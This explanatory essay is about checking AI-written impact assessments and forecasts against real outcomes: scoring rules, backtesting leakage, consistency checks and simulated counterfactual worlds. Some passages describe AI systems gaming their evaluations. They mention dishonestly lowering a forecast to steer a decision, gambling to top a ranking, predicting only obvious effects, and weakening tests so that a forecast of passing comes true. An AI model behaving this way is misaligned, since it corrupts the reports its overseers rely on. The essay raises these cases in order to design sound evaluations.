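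Human judgement is also a good standard for what people mean. *NepPlural* (2026) tested how well AI models sort Nepali comments about migration by the attitude expressed. When the models had to choose an attitude for every comment, they agreed with one another but often assigned attitudes to comments that expressed none. For instance, they counted a question about savings abroad as support for migration. Only the native speakers' labels revealed the mistake. Once the models could answer that a comment expressed no attitude, they matched the other annotators' labels at least as well as a native speaker did.

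Automatic tests of software can be unfair too, because a person has to decide what they check. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, which uses such tests to grade AI systems on 731 programming tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject code that works. Others check too little and accept incomplete work. Five software engineers reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken tasks, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. The engineers had the instructions, the tests and a working solution, so they could look for the fault directly instead of predicting whether an AI's code would work.

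## How can an impact assessment be checked without relying on human forecasts?

A team can check an AI impact assessment by making the change and seeing whether the predicted effects occur, instead of asking a colleague whether the assessment looks right. The team has to make the predictions specific beforehand, because once people know the result, they can almost always fit it to a vague prediction.

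If an AI system predicts only that a new checkout page "will be faster", the prediction is too vague to score. The team could score a prediction that gives an 80% chance that, over the first 14 days, customers with the new page will on average finish paying 5–15% sooner than customers with the old one. The team should save the prediction with a date and decide in advance how to treat awkward cases, such as a day when the whole site is down.

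An A/B test estimates the effect of a change directly. A staged release gives the change to, say, 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, which limits the damage if something goes wrong. It works like an A/B test if the team picks the early users at random, but not if they are volunteers or staff. A test suite, a collection of automatic checks on a program, costs little to run and often produces results within hours, but it detects only problems that someone thought to write a check for.

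A company that tracks 1,000 measures during an A/B test can also find effects that an assessment left out. But at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 measures will seem to change even if the new version does nothing. Repeating the test removes most of these false positives, because only two or three of the 50 are likely to cross the threshold again by chance.

If an assessment predicts that an update will break the refund page and the team fixes the page before releasing the update, nothing breaks and the warning can look mistaken. The team can still check the warning by running the update on a private copy of the system without the fix.

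### The option nobody took

Many assessments contain conditional forecasts, which describe what will happen if the team makes a change and what will happen if it doesn't. The team does one or the other, so it can't score both forecasts.

Scoring only the option taken can also reward dishonesty. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecast is 60% for A and 80% for B, and the manager pays experts for improving the forecast for the developer hired. An expert who believes the true chances are 70% for A and 80% for B earns nothing by being honest, because the manager will hire B, whose forecast is already right. If the expert corrects A's forecast to 70% but falsely lowers B's below that, the manager will hire A and pay for the correction. An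 AI system trained on scores like these could learn to do the same.

The team can fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. If the team chooses an option with probability d, and the forecast for it would normally score s, the forecaster receives s/d when the team chooses that option and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is d × s/d = s, whatever d is, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make honesty the single best strategy if the decision-maker is certain to reject one of the options.

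*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that randomizing some decisions means sometimes taking an option that looks worse. Suppose a team makes 200 decisions a year between two options and rolls a 20-sided die each time. On a 20 it tosses a coin, and otherwise it takes the option with the better forecast. About ten decisions a year will be random, and in about five of them the team will take the option that looked worse. If each of those five costs $20,000, the team pays $100,000 a year for ten random trials. The scores will also be noisy, because when the team takes an option that had a 1 in 40 chance of being chosen, the score for that forecast is multiplied by 40.

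Commenters on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a post about using betting markets to make decisions, discuss a similar scheme that uses a die. One objects that the scheme works only for people who agree to follow it. For example, someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them cannot make Apple roll a die to decide whether to sue.

An A/B test avoids most of the drawbacks of deciding at random, because some users get one option while others get the other. A team needs random decisions only for changes it cannot split between users.

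### Accurate conditional forecasts that mislead

An accurate conditional forecast can still be a poor guide to an action's effect. Suppose a company withdraws an update only when complaints are high. The forecast "if we withdraw the update, complaints this month will be high" may well be right, even though withdrawing the update reduces complaints. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight distinguishes P(A|B), the chance of A if we observe B, from P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if we bring B about.

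Basing the decision on the forecasts does not automatically solve this. In one of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands the same way every time, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser tosses only the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. People should pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads, because if they discover before the toss that B always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

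In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson, the economist who proposed such markets, quotes an account of a trial in which people did bid far more for B. He replies that the bias arises when people learn something new between setting a price and deciding, and that it should disappear if the decision is random or comes right after the forecast. In AI impact assessments, the AI system should likewise have the same information as the decision-makers and make its final forecast just before they decide.

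*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems to be weaker at conditional forecasts than at plain ones. In November 2026, researchers at the institute thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with ordinary people.

### Running the same world twice

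In a simulated world, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers copy a saved game, change one thing in the copy, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let it run.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran edited and unedited copies of such games and compared the differences with those that eleven AI models had predicted. They scored the predicted sizes like this:

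score = 1 − (total error of the predicted effects / total size of the real effects)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. Most models got the direction of the effect right more often than chance, but nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 when they had reports on the whole game world. Their errors were at least roughly 30% larger than if they had always predicted no effect. Two copies of a game drift apart by chance, so even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game could reach only about 0.39. That randomness does not explain the negative scores, because a model could have scored 0 by always predicting no effect.

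The models changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo, an edit that should make little or no difference, as after a real edit. A software team can run the same check by asking the AI system to assess a change that does nothing, such as rewording a code comment, and counting the effects it predicts. This takes almost no effort and needs no human forecast.

Skill in a game may not carry over to companies and governments. Lee and colleagues point out that Freeciv's worlds are simplified and its computer players follow fixed rules, whereas people adapt.

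### Replaying past changes

Backtesting is faster than waiting for results. A team takes a change it made last year, gives the AI system only what people knew at the time, and compares its assessment with what happened.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a backtest from 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. They stored about 10,000 web pages for each question so that AI systems could search for information without finding later news. The most accurate of the four models they compared, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about $0.55 a question, or under $800 for the whole set.

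The main danger is that information from after the chosen date leaks into the assessment. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran until January 2026, seemed to use such information when it answered these questions.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes subtler kinds of leakage. Suppose researchers in 2025 reuse a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question has already been settled can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for similar reasons. Search engines can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

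If a team tests an AI system on the team's own past changes, the outcomes are less likely to be in the model's training data, because the code history is private. But if the team uses only changes that caused an outage, the system can score well by always predicting trouble. The team also has to remove notes written after each change that reveal the outcome, such as a programmer's explanation of why the change was reversed.

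Even faint leakage can inflate a score a great deal. Suppose an honest forecast gives an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. Half the leak has brought 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general rule. If a leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the remaining error is 1 − w of the original, and the share of the Brier score that disappears is

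1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

To test how leaked outcomes affect a backtest, researchers trained two copies of a model on documents about 988 questions, but only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. A single leaked document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and only 0.010 on the easiest fifth. A leaky backtest therefore exaggerates a model's skill most on surprising outcomes, which are the ones a team most needs warning about.

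Researchers often check for leakage, where a model has already seen the answers, by comparing its scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie prove that this comparison cannot measure leakage by itself, because scores can also fall as a model's legitimate knowledge of recent events goes out of date. Four of five leading models appeared to have leakage on questions whose answers they could not have seen. A better test is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy on questions resolved just after the training data ends, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers.

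A team can avoid leakage through training by replaying only changes whose results came in after the model's release. But this leaves few changes to replay, and the team has to start again with each new model.

### What the rules of probability can catch

Some errors can be detected without knowing any outcome. If an AI system gives a 30% chance that an update will break the refund page and a 20% chance that it will break any page at all, at least one of these forecasts must be wrong.

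Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this idea for AI systems that are better at a task than the people checking them. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns does not change who is winning, but the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. People who could never beat the program could therefore prove that some of its evaluations were wrong, although not which ones.

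*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models' forecasts of events against ten rules of probability, and checked whether models that broke the rules more also had worse Brier scores. The table gives the correlations for three of the rules and for all ten combined.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
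|---|---|---|
| The chances of A and of not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of the rules are clearly better guides to accuracy than others. Part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more accurate and more consistent.

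Forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question obeys the first two rules in the table but is useless. An AI system that reports half the true risk of every update could also pass many checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent with those rules but not reliably more accurate. Passing a check is therefore only weak evidence of skill, and weaker still if developers have trained the model to pass, although failing one proves an error.

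### Checking the steps

A reviewer can also check the reasons for a forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits an AI system's explanation into individual claims and traces each to a date, to find any that rely on later information. Splitting an impact assessment the same way can help a reviewer find claims about the present, such as which programs call which, and check them without forecasting.

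One question in Liptay and colleagues' backtest was whether a Nigerian lecturers' union would hold a national strike of at least a week. Claude Opus 4.6 gave this a 72% chance, relying heavily on the union president's statement that the next phase would be "total". No such strike took place. At the same press conference, the president had said the union would meet later to decide when to begin. A reviewer could have found the weak step in the model's reasoning without forecasting anything, just by checking whether the union had committed to a date.

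Expert forecasters examined 130 of the model's worst forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in 24. They knew the outcomes, which may have made the errors easier to see. They found no such errors in the other 106, so even a careful check of the reasoning would not have identified most of these forecasts as bad.

Neither Tóth's study of programmers nor Kim and colleagues' study of peer review tested whether checking individual claims helps reviewers judge a whole assessment more accurately. It might not, because the conclusion can be exaggerated even when every step is true. A reviewer who confirms 20 claims may also become too confident that nothing is missing.

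A team can measure how much an assessment misses by planting effects for it to find. For example, engineers could add ten hidden dependencies to a private copy of a program, then ask an AI system to assess a change that would break them. If the system finds seven, its recall on planted dependencies is 70%. Its recall on natural ones may be lower, since engineers can plant only the kinds of dependency they think of.

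### One database change, claim by claim

Suppose an online shop keeps every order it has ever received in one large database table. It wants to move orders more than two years old to an archive, and an AI system writes the impact assessment. The team can sort the claims by when it could settle them:

| Claim | How to settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Only four programs read old orders | Search the code and the log of database requests | Today |
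| The move will take under three hours and lose no records | Run it on a full copy and compare the records | Today |
| The monthly sales report will fail | Run the report on the copy | Today |
| Order pages will load 20% faster | Send page requests at random to a copy with the archive or one without | Weeks |
| The share of customers who contact support each month will rise from 2.0% to 2.2% | Archive the orders of randomly chosen customers first | Weeks |
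| The archive will save $300,000 over five years | Wait, and estimate what storage would have cost otherwise | Years |
| Nobody will urgently need the old orders for a lawsuit | Wait | Years, if ever |

The checks that the team can do today can still miss programs. A month's log would miss one that runs once a year to prepare the tax return, and the code search might miss it if another department keeps it elsewhere.

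The two claims that take weeks need different experiments. To test the effect on page speed, the team has to compare two copies of the database. If it instead archived the orders of 10% of customers and compared their page speeds with everyone else's, it might find no difference, because all customers share the same table and a smaller table is faster for all of them. To test the effect on support, the team can compare groups of customers, but it needs about 80,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%. A smaller shop could not settle this claim, and should not treat "no significant difference" as proof that a forecast of no effect was correct.

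No short test can settle the last two claims. The team can check the figures behind the claimed five-year saving, such as the current price of storage, but a correct price today does not prove the saving. For the claim about lawsuits, it makes more sense to ask what would happen if it were wrong. If staff can restore an old order from the archive within an hour, the team can go ahead without knowing whether the claim is true.

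### Outcomes are noisy, slow and open to gaming

Someone might object that outcomes are hardly a better standard than human judgement. One bad week can make a good forecast look wrong, important effects take years to appear, and people can manipulate whatever a company measures.

Noise is a serious problem for small teams. Liptay and colleagues found that a newer version of Google's Gemini improved on the previous version's Brier score by 0.009 on their 1,417 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.016. With 100 questions, the interval would have been almost four times as wide, too wide to distinguish the difference from luck. A company that scores 100 changes a year can tell a good AI system from a useless one, but it cannot rank two good ones. Collecting more results averages out random noise but does not correct a false belief that all the reviewers share.

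The delay is harder to overcome. Teams can substitute early results for later ones, but the early effect may be the opposite of the later one, as when worse search results raised Bing's revenue in the short run. For effects that take years, human judgement may be the only evidence available when a team has to decide, and the team should label claims based on it as unverified.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe one way a forecaster can game a ranking. Before an evenly matched election, the forecaster treats one side's victory as certain and bases every other forecast on it. Half the time these forecasts are badly wrong, but the other half they beat those of every honest forecaster. If several AI systems gamble this way, one of them will probably top the ranking. Scoring forecasts about many unrelated changes makes the trick much less likely to work.

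An AI system can also raise its score by predicting only a few obvious effects. Asking a fixed set of questions about every change, like the 12 that developers answer at the company Borg and colleagues studied, prevents this better than letting the system choose its own claims. The system that writes a change should also not be able to edit the tests, because it could forecast that every test will pass and then weaken the tests so that they do.
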